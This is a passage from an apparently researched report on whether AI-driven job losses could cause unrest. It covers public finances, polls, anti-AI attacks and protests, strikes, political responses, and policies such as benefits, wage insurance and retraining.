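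But AI would also make the economy bigger, which would raise revenue. Dynan and colleagues modelled the effect on US government debt over 30 years if policy stayed the same. The debt figures below are the official projection of 175% of GDP minus the reductions they estimate. Debt is now 101% of GDP.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
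|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | No change | Everyone, in proportion | 136% of GDP |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | No change | Richest fifth, through pay and capital | 126% |
| Mass displacement | 1 point | 6% fewer | Richest fifth, through capital only | 126% |
| Mass displacement with higher pay at the top | 1 point | 6% fewer | Richest fifth, through pay and capital | 81% |

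Even when 6% of workers are displaced and all the gains go to capital, debt ends up 49 points lower than in the official projection. The government loses a lot of revenue because the tax on capital is low, as the last two rows show, but faster growth more than makes up for it.

Dynan and colleagues warn that this improvement is partly an illusion. When gains are shared, 30 of the 39 points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. Pensions already being paid, for instance, rise with prices, not average incomes. Voters might see that as a broken promise, and governments have usually let most kinds of spending grow with the economy. The model could therefore show healthy public finances because it assumes cuts, relative to everyone else's income, that would anger people.

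The speed of job losses matters too. In the model, they build up over 30 years alongside the gains in output. If the losses came within three years and most of the gains later, tax revenue would fall first. US states in particular would have to raise taxes or cut services such as schools and policing almost immediately, because their budget rules generally don't let them borrow to cover running costs.

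Some countries could lose the revenue permanently. If a Philippine call centre closes because its American client has bought an AI system, the Philippines loses the wages and the tax on them, while the profits go to companies abroad. Any resulting growth in the United States does not add to the Philippine budget. The threat to public finances is therefore probably more serious for countries that sell office work than for those that sell AI.

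Governments can also change what they tax. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a US bill that would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and that developers charge for. Bridgewater estimates that a 35% token tax could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030, according to *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026), an article on the trade site HedgeCo.Net. Raising that much would require customers to spend about $1.7 trillion on taxable AI use, so the tax would bring in large sums only if AI had become a huge industry, which is also when governments would most need the money. The harder problem is that the companies paying the tax would by then have enormous resources to lobby against it.

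### The case for calm

AI has so far reduced employment in a way that would make mass protest hard to organise. Most of the loss seems to come from jobs that employers never fill, so there is no large group of dismissed workers in one place. Dynan and colleagues point out that if demand for an occupation falls gradually, fewer people are laid off because some workers retire and newcomers choose other fields.

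That might not last in a recession. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. Firms may put off dismissing people while business is good, then do it all at once when sales fall. A slow decline in hiring could therefore turn into a wave of layoffs when other employers have stopped hiring and tax revenue is falling. This is the most serious weakness in the case for calm, because it could happen even if AI doesn't improve any faster.

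The people affected are also scattered. Bookkeepers, junior programmers and call-centre staff work in many places for different employers, and few belong to a union. That makes a strike less likely, but it may not prevent street protests. Activists used social media to organise the first *indignados* demonstrations in Spain, which brought together people who had never shared a workplace. Job losses could still be concentrated in a few cities. If AI replaced most call-centre staff in a city that depends on those jobs, its people would be in much the same position as those of a mill town.

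Elections let people punish the government for job losses with little effort and no risk of arrest, which makes riots less likely. They don't necessarily prevent instability, since voters may destroy an established party or elect someone who wants to weaken the courts. And elections relieve anger only if governments can do something about its cause. If several governments in a row fail to, voters may lose faith in elections.

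Older populations tend to be more peaceful. Henrik Urdal (2006) found that countries where people aged 15 to 24 made up more than 35% of adults were about two and a half times as likely to have an internal armed conflict as countries with the age structure of a typical rich country. In the United States, that age group makes up about 16% of adults. Poor countries with young populations also tend to have weaker governments, so age probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Ageing also means fewer young people need jobs each year, though it strains public finances because pensions and health care take up more of the budget.

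Cheaper goods and services would make up for some of the harm. If a household spends 15% of its budget on things that AI makes 40% cheaper, its cost of living falls by 6%. That would offset little of the loss for someone whose income fell by a quarter, as the displaced Pennsylvania workers' did. But even with unemployment at 12%, most people would still have their jobs, and they would be better off provided that companies passed on their savings and that rent, which AI does little to reduce, didn't rise enough to cancel out the gain. They would then have a reason to oppose anyone who wanted to overturn the system.

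## Is anger about AI and jobs already causing protest or violence?

Anger about AI has led to protests, threats and a few attacks, but fear of job loss was not the stated motive in any of the attacks described here. The attackers gave other reasons, such as human extinction, surveillance, war and local data centres. Worry about jobs is widespread but has mostly appeared in opinion polls, strikes and parliamentary debates.

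### Who expects unrest?

In Britain, 22% of the public and 34% of university students think AI will eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). The polling firm Opinium surveyed 2,000 members of the public and 1,000 university students in April. The 12-point gap between the two groups is well outside its margin of error of about 3.5 points.

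Far more people are worried about job losses from AI than expect unrest. The survey found that 69% of workers and 68% of students were worried about the economic impact of these losses. When asked to choose between two statements, 57% of the public chose the statement that AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment, and 17% chose the statement that it will create at least as many as it eliminates. Neither statement fits someone who expects a small net loss, so the 57% may include some people with fairly moderate views.

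Workers worry less about themselves. Only 38% were worried that AI would replace their own job, though among graduates it was 45%.

The 22% figure is also ambiguous. King's College London describes these people as believing that AI *will* cause unrest, but the slides in *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) describe them as thinking it *could*, which someone can believe without thinking unrest is likely.

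People who expect unrest are not necessarily willing to join it. Students were more likely than the public to expect unrest, but they were also more likely to call AI positive for humanity (43% compared with 24%). Believing that others will protest can even make someone less likely to take part. In a 2016 experiment in Hong Kong, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many of their classmates planned to join a pro-democracy march. Students who learned that the number was higher than they had thought became less likely to go.

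However, a small number of people can cause unrest. If 22% of Britain's roughly 56 million people aged 16 and over expect it, that is about 12 million people. If only 1% of them protested, that would be 120,000 people. The survey can't show whether even that many would.

People might blame wealthy investors and large companies. 65% of the public think the economic benefits of AI will go mainly to these groups, and 7% think society will share them fairly.

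Most Americans are also pessimistic about AI, usually because of immediate concerns such as automation at work or damage to human relationships (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) cites polls in which 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology and 31% trusted their government to regulate it responsibly, one of the lowest figures in the world. Abrams, a researcher on extremism, argues that some people turn to violence when they lose trust in government. But Americans' trust in government has been falling for decades, so this loss of trust can't explain why attacks connected with AI would begin in 2026.

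### The attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco

On April 6, 2026, someone shot at the home of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were inside but were not hurt. Days earlier, Gibson had spoken in favour of rezoning land for a data centre, a large building full of computers that run AI. A separate commission approved the plan, and the council had not yet voted on it, according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*.

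Apart from the note, there is little evidence of a motive, and police had not identified a suspect when CBS News reported on the shooting. Jobs came up in the local dispute as an argument for the data centre. Gibson told the meeting that construction would support about 300 jobs over three years, and the crowd booed him. Opponents of data centres more often complain about electricity bills and water use than about jobs. A neighbourhood group that opposed the project condemned the shooting and denied any part in it. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reports that opposition in the county had been widespread but never before violent.

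Four days later, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatened people at the company's headquarters. Nobody was injured. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), federal prosecutors say he was carrying a document that argued against AI and called for killing AI executives and investors. The federal complaint quotes his writing about "our impending extinction", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The prosecutors' account doesn't mention jobs.

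He also faces state charges, including two counts of attempted murder. The case had not reached trial by July, when a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing and new details emerged about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His writing is good evidence of what he feared but may not fully explain why he allegedly acted when millions of others with similar fears did not.

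A second incident followed at Altman's home within days, but jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) gives no motive for it. The newsletter suggests that job losses could matter indirectly, because many young people hear that AI is the reason they can't find work, and some may come to see AI executives as justified targets. People worried about unemployment could then sympathize with an attacker who feared human extinction. This is plausible, but the newsletter bases it partly on Instagram reactions, which are a poor guide to what most young people think.

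### Sabotage in Europe

Anarchist groups have carried out most of the recent sabotage of AI and other technology in Europe, and their statements are mostly about war, surveillance and the environment. The table lists the attacks, including the two American ones, that *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) gives in its timeline for November 2025 to April 2026.

| Date | Target | Stated or apparent motive |
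|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AI data centre site in Meudon, France | Surveillance, border control and the war in Gaza |
| January 2026 | Power cables in Berlin | Fossil fuels and the electricity that AI data centres use |
| April 6 | Councillor's home in Indianapolis | A local data centre |
| April 7 | Research centre site in Pisa, and power facilities near Bourges, France | Links between technology, research and war |
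| April 10 | Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | Human extinction |

The Berlin attack cut off power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The Vulkangruppe, the anarchist network that claimed responsibility, has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, so its campaign began more than a decade before ChatGPT. Generative AI seems to have given existing groups new targets more than it has created new groups. GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism and technology, also sees the recent violence as a continuation of older patterns, with attackers targeting either infrastructure or people who represent technology.

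Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thinks separate groups and individuals are choosing similar targets for different reasons, rather than acting as part of a coordinated campaign. He also thinks the attack on Altman could inspire imitators.

Two later incidents had some connection with AI. In June the FBI said it had stopped a plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House. Abrams reports that one suspect had been in contact with a group whose grievances included data centres' water use. That is a weak link to AI and no link to jobs. In September protesters ransacked an AI lab and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres, according to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026).

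### How does this compare with other political violence?

Attacks over AI are a very small part of political violence in the United States. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) classed seven attacks and plots in 2025, or 9%, as acts of personal grievance, which implies a total of roughly 78. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, which counts differently, recorded 40 attacks and 31 deaths that year, according to WaterISAC's *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026* (2026).

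The Indianapolis and San Francisco attacks, the two clearly connected to AI, would make up less than 3% of ISD's annual total or 5% of the other total. Neither attack killed anyone. Including the second incident at Altman's home and the alleged White House plot would raise the number to four, though those two may have had little to do with AI.

Abrams says anti-technology violence is accelerating, but a few incidents within ten weeks don't establish a trend. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out that two incidents aren't a unified movement. But the true number of attacks may be higher. Lubrano notes that no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists, and that researchers often classify them as something else, such as anarchist or environmentalist violence.

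In May, US law enforcement agencies warned that rapid adoption of AI could fuel civil unrest, especially in cities such as New York, according to the OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026). The warning isn't evidence that unrest has begun. Abrams worries that police who monitor peaceful opponents of data centres as a security threat will confirm those people's suspicions of the government.

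### Protests against data centres

Peaceful protest is much more common than violence, and most of it has been about data centres. ACLED, which collects data on protests and political violence around the world, counted about 75 US demonstrations against data centres in the first four months of 2026. More than 40% of them, or at least 30, were in April, according to ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026). That was roughly as many as were held against President Trump that month, but only about 4% of the month's 789 demonstrations of all kinds.

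Police have arrested residents at public meetings about data centres, and local officials have received threats, according to Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) found that some of the most threatening online language about AI concerns local decisions on data centres.

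Opponents of data centres have also had some success. Gizmodo reports that they have formed groups in 49 states and that 75 projects were disrupted in the first quarter of 2026. A survey nine months earlier found Americans about evenly split on data centres, but opposition has since grown.

Anger about jobs could be part of the opposition to data centres. An accountant who fears for her career can protest against a data centre more easily than against the software it runs. Data centres would then be a physical target, as threshing machines were for farm labourers in 1830. The Soufan Center also found that anti-AI content online often includes complaints about inequality and the concentration of wealth, which are close to complaints about jobs.

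However, local problems such as higher bills and noise are enough to explain the protests against data centres, even without any fear of unemployment. About 42% of Americans live within five miles of an operating or planned data centre, according to Pew figures that ACLED cites, and many of them could face these problems whatever happens to their jobs. One way to test whether fear for jobs also matters would be to compare towns with similar data centre plans. If it does, protests should be larger in towns where more people do work that AI can do.

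### Strikes over AI

Workers have gone on strike over AI, and unlike the people who attacked data centres or executives, they were openly trying to protect their work. In 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers struck for 148 days for better pay from streaming and limits on AI. Their new contract lets studios use AI but bars them from forcing writers to use it or from paying writers less because a machine produced the first draft. Actors struck for 118 days that year and won the right to refuse digital copies of themselves and to be paid for any they allow.

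The strike by American video game performers, which began in July 2024 and lasted nearly eleven months, was more clearly about AI. The union and the companies had agreed on most other issues before it started. Performers feared that companies would use recordings of their voices and movements to generate new performances without them.

About 45,000 dockworkers closed US ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024 in a strike over pay and automation. They were worried about automated port machinery, not generative AI, but their strike shows how much power workers can have before machines replace them. Employers soon offered a 62% pay rise over six years, and the final contract kept limits on automated equipment.

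These workers all had a union, a contract to negotiate and skills that their employers still needed. Like the British miners in 1984, they acted early. Young people who can't get hired have no employer to strike against, so strikes are a poor measure of anger among the people most affected by AI.

### What do politicians say about AI and jobs?

Most politicians who discuss AI and work want to speed up AI adoption. Chueri and Törnberg examined 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 for *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026). They searched for terms related to AI, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 speeches about AI and work and classify what each speaker said. The model's judgment of whether a speech was relevant matched a human coder's in 98% of the cases checked.

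Speeches about AI and work rose from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to about 0.6% in early 2026. When speakers proposed a response, 55% of the proposals were for investment and wider adoption, 22% for regulation or restrictions, and 21% for training. Only 2% were for compensation, such as unemployment insurance or a basic income.

Parties disagree mainly about whether AI is a threat to workers at all. Radical-left politicians described AI as a threat to work in about 90% of their speeches that took a clear view. Liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right politicians described it as an opportunity in 80% to 86% of such speeches and as a threat in about a third, as some speeches did both. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often.

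The radical right's enthusiasm for AI is surprising, because Europeans whose jobs were vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to support radical-right parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI fits these parties' language about national strength and not falling behind other countries. The parties could also benefit from job losses without mentioning AI, by blaming immigration or the political elite for people's insecurity. So the speeches don't show which parties would gain votes if many more people lost work.

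Parties in government are also somewhat more positive about AI than parties in opposition, even after Chueri and Törnberg allow for ideology and country. A party that praises AI in office may therefore become less positive about it after losing an election. The speeches end in April 2026 and provide little evidence of what parliaments have passed. The researchers expect positions to shift if job losses become more visible.

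### Have voters reacted?

The clearest electoral backlash has been local. ACLED reports that voters in Festus, Missouri, a town of 12,000, removed all four council members who were up for re-election after the council approved a data centre. This result is easier to interpret than a national election, in which people vote on many issues at once, but it is evidence of anger about a data centre, not about jobs.

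State politicians are responding to public anger. By June, 14 states were considering a temporary ban on new data centres, according to Abrams. Maine came closest to introducing one, but its governor vetoed the bill in April. Technology companies are also trying to influence the outcome. Abrams reports that some of the largest spent a combined $50 million on federal lobbying over nine months before the 2026 midterm elections, and more through political action committees.

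Senator Bernie Sanders has linked data centres and jobs more directly than most politicians. In October 2025 he released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million US jobs within a decade. That is more than 60% of all US jobs, far above the other forecasts. A few months later he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national ban on building new AI data centres until further notice.

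Local bans would do little to protect jobs, because an insurer in Maine can use software that runs in Virginia. A national ban could slow AI down by making computing power scarcer and more expensive, though developers might build abroad instead. A ban could satisfy voters who support it because of their electricity bills, but it might not satisfy those who want to protect their jobs.

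## What could keep job loss from turning into instability?

The best-supported ways to limit unrest are to avoid deep cuts in public spending and to keep paying benefits while people look for work. Researchers have measured how spending cuts affect protests and how unemployment benefits affect crime, but nobody has tested whether any policy prevents unrest over AI. Retraining is more popular than either approach, but its record is weaker and it works only if there are other jobs to train for.

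### Spending cuts and unrest

In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth counted the riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions that the New York Times reported in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 of these incidents a year when their governments raised spending, and small cuts made no difference. The average rose to 2.7 when cuts exceeded 3% of GDP, and to about 4 when they reached 5%.

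A recession could cause both cuts and protests, so Ponticelli and Voth also looked at cuts that governments seem to have copied from their neighbours. When nearby countries cut spending by 1% of GDP, a government typically cut its own by about 0.5% the following year. The researchers left out neighbours that had unrest themselves, in case protests had spread across the border. By this method, a cut of 2.5% of GDP led to 1.7 more incidents per 10 million people, compared with an average of 0.7 a year.

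The size of this effect is very uncertain. The margin of error runs from 0.2 to 3.2 incidents, and the simple correlation is a tenth as large. Ponticelli and Voth suggest that governments avoid cuts when they expect protests, which would make the simple correlation too low.

For the years after 1970, the study could also control for unemployment. Rising unemployment had no clear link with unrest once spending and economic growth were taken into account, though growth probably captures some of the harm from job losses. Tax rises also had little effect. The link between spending cuts and unrest appeared mainly in full democracies, perhaps because autocracies suppress protests or keep them out of the news.

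If AI reduced tax revenue, national governments could borrow to avoid such cuts, but most US states would need higher taxes or federal money.

### What happens when benefits run out?

In Brazil, workers who had claimed unemployment benefits after one layoff could claim again only if the next came at least 16 months later. *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio, 2022) compared about 271,000 workers whose next layoff came within 60 days of that limit. Those laid off just after it received 2.6 more monthly payments on average than those laid off just before it, but the two groups were otherwise much alike.

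Within six months, prosecutors had charged about 37 in every 10,000 workers who just missed out and 29 in every 10,000 who just qualified. This 21% reduction was enough to cancel out the rise in crime that follows a layoff. The average reduction is only borderline statistically significant, but among workers under 30 it was 30% and more precisely estimated.

The benefit lasted only while workers received the payments. When the payments ran out, arrests of people caught committing a crime rose by 36%, and by 55% among younger workers. Over three years, there was no clear difference between those who had qualified and those who hadn't. Workers who qualified also stayed unemployed for longer, so finding a job doesn't explain why they stayed out of trouble. Being able to pay their bills is a more likely explanation.

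The result may not apply to richer countries, since Danish research found no effect of benefits on crime. It also concerns crime by individuals rather than unrest. But when benefits run out matters for AI job losses, because workers in exposed occupations already take longer to find jobs. Most US states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. If 25% of unemployed people find work each month, 18% are still looking after six months. That share rises to 26% if only 20% find work each month.

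### Does retraining work?

On average, training programmes help a little. David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an Anthropic economist, reviewed 56 randomised US trials in a paper published by Anthropic. Offering someone a training place raised their chance of having a job by two to three percentage points and their earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. At that rate, offering places to a million people would cost about $13 billion and put only 20,000 to 30,000 more of them in work.

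A few programmes do much better. Per Scholas trains low-income adults for jobs in information technology and works closely with employers. In two randomised trials with 1,143 people, it raised annual earnings by about 15%, in one trial over ten years, according to Social Programs That Work's *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*. Both trials took place at the same site in the Bronx, and attempts to copy such programmes have often failed. Work Shift, a newsletter on education and employment, reports that building the relationships with employers can take years, and that these programmes aren't designed for skilled professionals, who may need years of retraining to recover their old income.

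The main US federal retraining programme rarely moves people into work that is less exposed to automation. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), from Google DeepMind, examined 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 and found that many participants returned to their old field. Very few participants received formal training, though, so this is a poor test of retraining. Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) describes another study, which found that training helped displaced workers even in occupations at risk of automation. Both findings can be true, since people can earn more without moving to a safer occupation.

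### Wage insurance and short-time work

Wage insurance pays displaced workers who take a lower-paid job part of the difference in pay. Under a US programme for workers aged 50 or over who had lost work to foreign trade, someone who went from $48,000 a year to $40,000 could receive half the difference, or $4,000 a year, for up to two years.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used this age limit to compare workers just above and below 50 in a sample of 76,500, accounting for other benefits that become easier to get at 50. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, and they earned over $18,000 more across four years, not counting the subsidy. The employment gain had disappeared by the fourth year. Even so, lower benefit payments and higher tax revenue more than covered what the government spent on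 the subsidy.

That is a better record than most training. But small trials in Canada and Germany, with stricter conditions, found much weaker effects. A national programme might also help some workers partly by making it harder for others to get the same jobs. The wider trade programme failed to reach many of the people it was meant for, according to Equitable Growth (2026), and Congress let it lapse for newly displaced workers in 2022. A version for AI would need someone to certify that AI had caused each job loss, which employers have so far been unwilling to do on official forms.

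Short-time work is meant to prevent layoffs. A firm that loses a fifth of its orders can cut everyone's hours by a fifth, and the state makes up part of the lost pay. In *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions*, Giupponi and Landais (2022) compared similar Italian firms that were and weren't eligible for the subsidies during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. The subsidies greatly reduced hours and kept many more people on the payroll. The researchers told Bocconi University that short-time work suits temporary shocks, because in a lasting one it can keep workers from moving to healthier firms. The subsidy only postpones the layoff if AI has permanently taken over the work.

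### What if there are too few jobs?

Retraining and wage insurance both depend on employers having jobs to fill. In June 2026 the United States had roughly one job opening for each unemployed person, according to Fortune (2026). If unemployment reached 12% and the number of openings stayed the same, there would be almost three unemployed people for each opening. Helping one of them get a job would often mean that another did not get it.

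Crépon and colleagues (2013) studied job-search help for young, educated people in France in a randomised trial. Those who got help found stable jobs sooner, but partly by taking jobs that those without help would have got, especially where the job market was weak.

Cash payments can support people even when there are no job openings. In a trial whose funders included Sam Altman, Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group $50 a month. Recipients were about 2 percentage points less likely to work than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. A companion study found that the money had little effect on their politics, but most recipients hadn't recently lost a career, so the trial can't show whether cash would calm people who had.

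Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. One study cited by Britto and colleagues found that this reduced property crime by 10%, although drug and alcohol incidents rose by 8%. Another study they cite estimated that a 10% increase in US relief spending during the Great Depression cut crime by 1.5%.

### Taxing automation and sharing its profits

US tax law encourages firms to replace people with machines. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated effective tax rates of 25.5% to 33.5% on labour and, after the 2017 tax cuts, about 5% on equipment and software. A higher tax on automation could narrow that gap and pay for benefits. Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of corporate power, called for a "robot tax" in his October 2025 report. Bridgewater favours a tax on AI tokens and invests in the markets that such a tax would affect.

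The main difficulty with taxing automation is distinguishing uses that replace workers from uses that help them. Software that reads medical scans might replace a radiologist or let her see more patients, and a tax on the software discourages both uses.

Public ownership would give people a share of AI profits without anyone having to define automation. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. The company has a financial interest in the idea, because a government that owns shares in AI companies has a reason to protect their profits. The more basic objection is that the fund would have to be very large. Paying $1,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $270 billion. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, it would have to hold $6.75 trillion, more than three times as much as Norway's oil fund.

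### Would slower adoption help?

If AI spreads more slowly, displaced workers have more time to find other work. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models an economy in which AI eventually takes over the same amount of work at any speed. The share of workers displaced each year is

displacement = i × k × a × (1 − a)

where i is the share of work that AI eventually takes over, k is the speed of adoption and a is how far adoption has got, from 0 to 1. Displacement peaks halfway through, at i × k ÷ 4. The paper's figures imply that i is about 35%.

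| Time for adoption to go from 10% to 90% | k | Peak displacement a year | Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.6 years | 0.3 | 2.6% of workers | 8% |
| 4.4 years | 1.0 | 8.8% of workers | 26% |

In the model, at most 2.6% of workers can retrain each year, so fast adoption creates a long queue, and some people give up. Even with slow adoption, each extra worker displaced at the peak costs other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. The employer doesn't pay that cost, which is a good argument for not leaving the pace of adoption entirely to firms.

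But slower adoption delays the benefits of AI. In the model, fast adoption is better overall if AI eventually raises productivity by more than 7.2%, after its own costs. Many economists expect more than that, but the calculation gives a displaced worker's loss no more weight than a shareholder's gain, and it leaves out unrest. Levy Yeyati, an economist at an Argentine university and the Inter-American Development Bank, has no obvious commercial stake in the result.

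Controlling the pace would also be hard. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* discusses Plan A, a proposal to put access to computing power under a central authority for several years and fund welfare by selling permits for data centres. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, one of the companies the plan would restrain, calls it too heavy-handed and doubts that permits alone could pay for the extra welfare.

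### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published a set of proposals for the United States in June, with stronger measures as unemployment rises.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who can't find a first job, rules to manage the pace of displacement |
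| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, and possibly taxes on AI use, a basic income and public wealth funds |

Preparing aid in advance makes sense, because many states run their benefits on old computer systems that took months to deliver emergency payments during the pandemic. But the unemployment rate alone is a weak trigger for that aid, because it is only 4% even though young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI has been falling for years. Anthropic recommends also watching wages and labor force participation, but doesn't say what level of either should prompt action.

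Anthropic sells the technology that may displace people, and at the time it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Fortune (2026) reports. It says it is willing to pay its fair share, but it puts taxes on AI use in the last group of measures, which it says it is not yet ready to advocate. On a strict reading, that group would not apply even in Anthropic's own extreme scenario for 2030, because unemployment would be 11.9%, below the 14.8% that the United States briefly reached in April 2020.

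### What have governments done?

Governments have mostly offered training. Fortune (2026) reports that the United States has more than 150 federal workforce programmes, which spend over $230 billion a year without a common strategy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised faster retraining and more research on AI and jobs, and since July 2026 federal student grants have covered courses as short as eight weeks. Trump answered "Right now, they're not" when a reporter asked him in June whether AI could cost truckers their jobs.

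Some states are working with RAISE US, the nonprofit behind the estimate of missing white-collar jobs. ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026) reports that it has more than $500 million and partners in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its backers include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, which all sell AI. At $13,000 per training place, $500 million would train about 38,000 people, while McKinsey expects that about 11 million people will need a new occupation within a decade.

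In January 2026 the British government set up a unit to study AI and the future of work, and expanded a plan to teach AI skills to 10 million workers by 2030. The training should do more for people whose jobs AI complements than for people whose jobs it replaces.

The European Union has a fund that helps pay for retraining and job-search support after large layoffs, including those caused by automation. It normally requires at least 200 dismissals, so it doesn't help when employers cut jobs by leaving them unfilled. The EU's AI Act regulates how employers use AI to hire, monitor and dismiss people, but it doesn't stop them from replacing people with AI.

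China has gone furthest in protecting people who already have jobs. Its labour law lets an employer end a contract after a major change in objective circumstances if the two sides can't agree on new terms. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities published the case of a man who collected map data by hand until his employer automated the work. The arbitrators ruled his dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's choice, not an outside event. A court in Hangzhou also ruled for a quality-control supervisor who lost his job after AI took over his work and he refused a 40% pay cut.

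Such rulings make dismissals more expensive, because employers in China owe double severance when a dismissal is unlawful. They don't forbid automation, and lower courts don't have to follow them as precedent. They could also make employers more reluctant to hire, which would shift the losses onto newcomers to the job market.

### Graduates who have never had a job

Most of these protections don't reach people looking for their first job, the group AI seems to have affected most. US unemployment insurance depends on past earnings, so a graduate who has never worked gets nothing, and one who had a part-time job may not have earned enough to qualify. China's unemployment insurance generally requires a year of contributions. France's main minimum-income benefit usually starts at age 25.

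Governments can choose to support new graduates who can't find work, as Denmark and Britain do. Danish graduates can join an unemployment insurance fund when they finish their course and claim benefits without having worked. British graduates can claim Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit that pays a single person under 25 a little over £300 a month. Britain also promises a six-month paid placement to young people who have been claiming for 18 months, though that is a long wait at the start of a career.

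Money would help graduates pay their bills but wouldn't give them work experience. Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration official who advises RAISE US, wants governments to expand apprenticeships, according to Work Shift. France more than doubled its number of apprentices to a million within five years, mostly in higher education, by paying employers a large subsidy for each apprentice. Lipson acknowledges that such subsidies can pay for training that firms would have provided anyway.

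They could also become very expensive. In the earlier example of a law firm whose software reviews documents, the government would have to pay the firm $50,000 a year to make training a junior as cheap as before.
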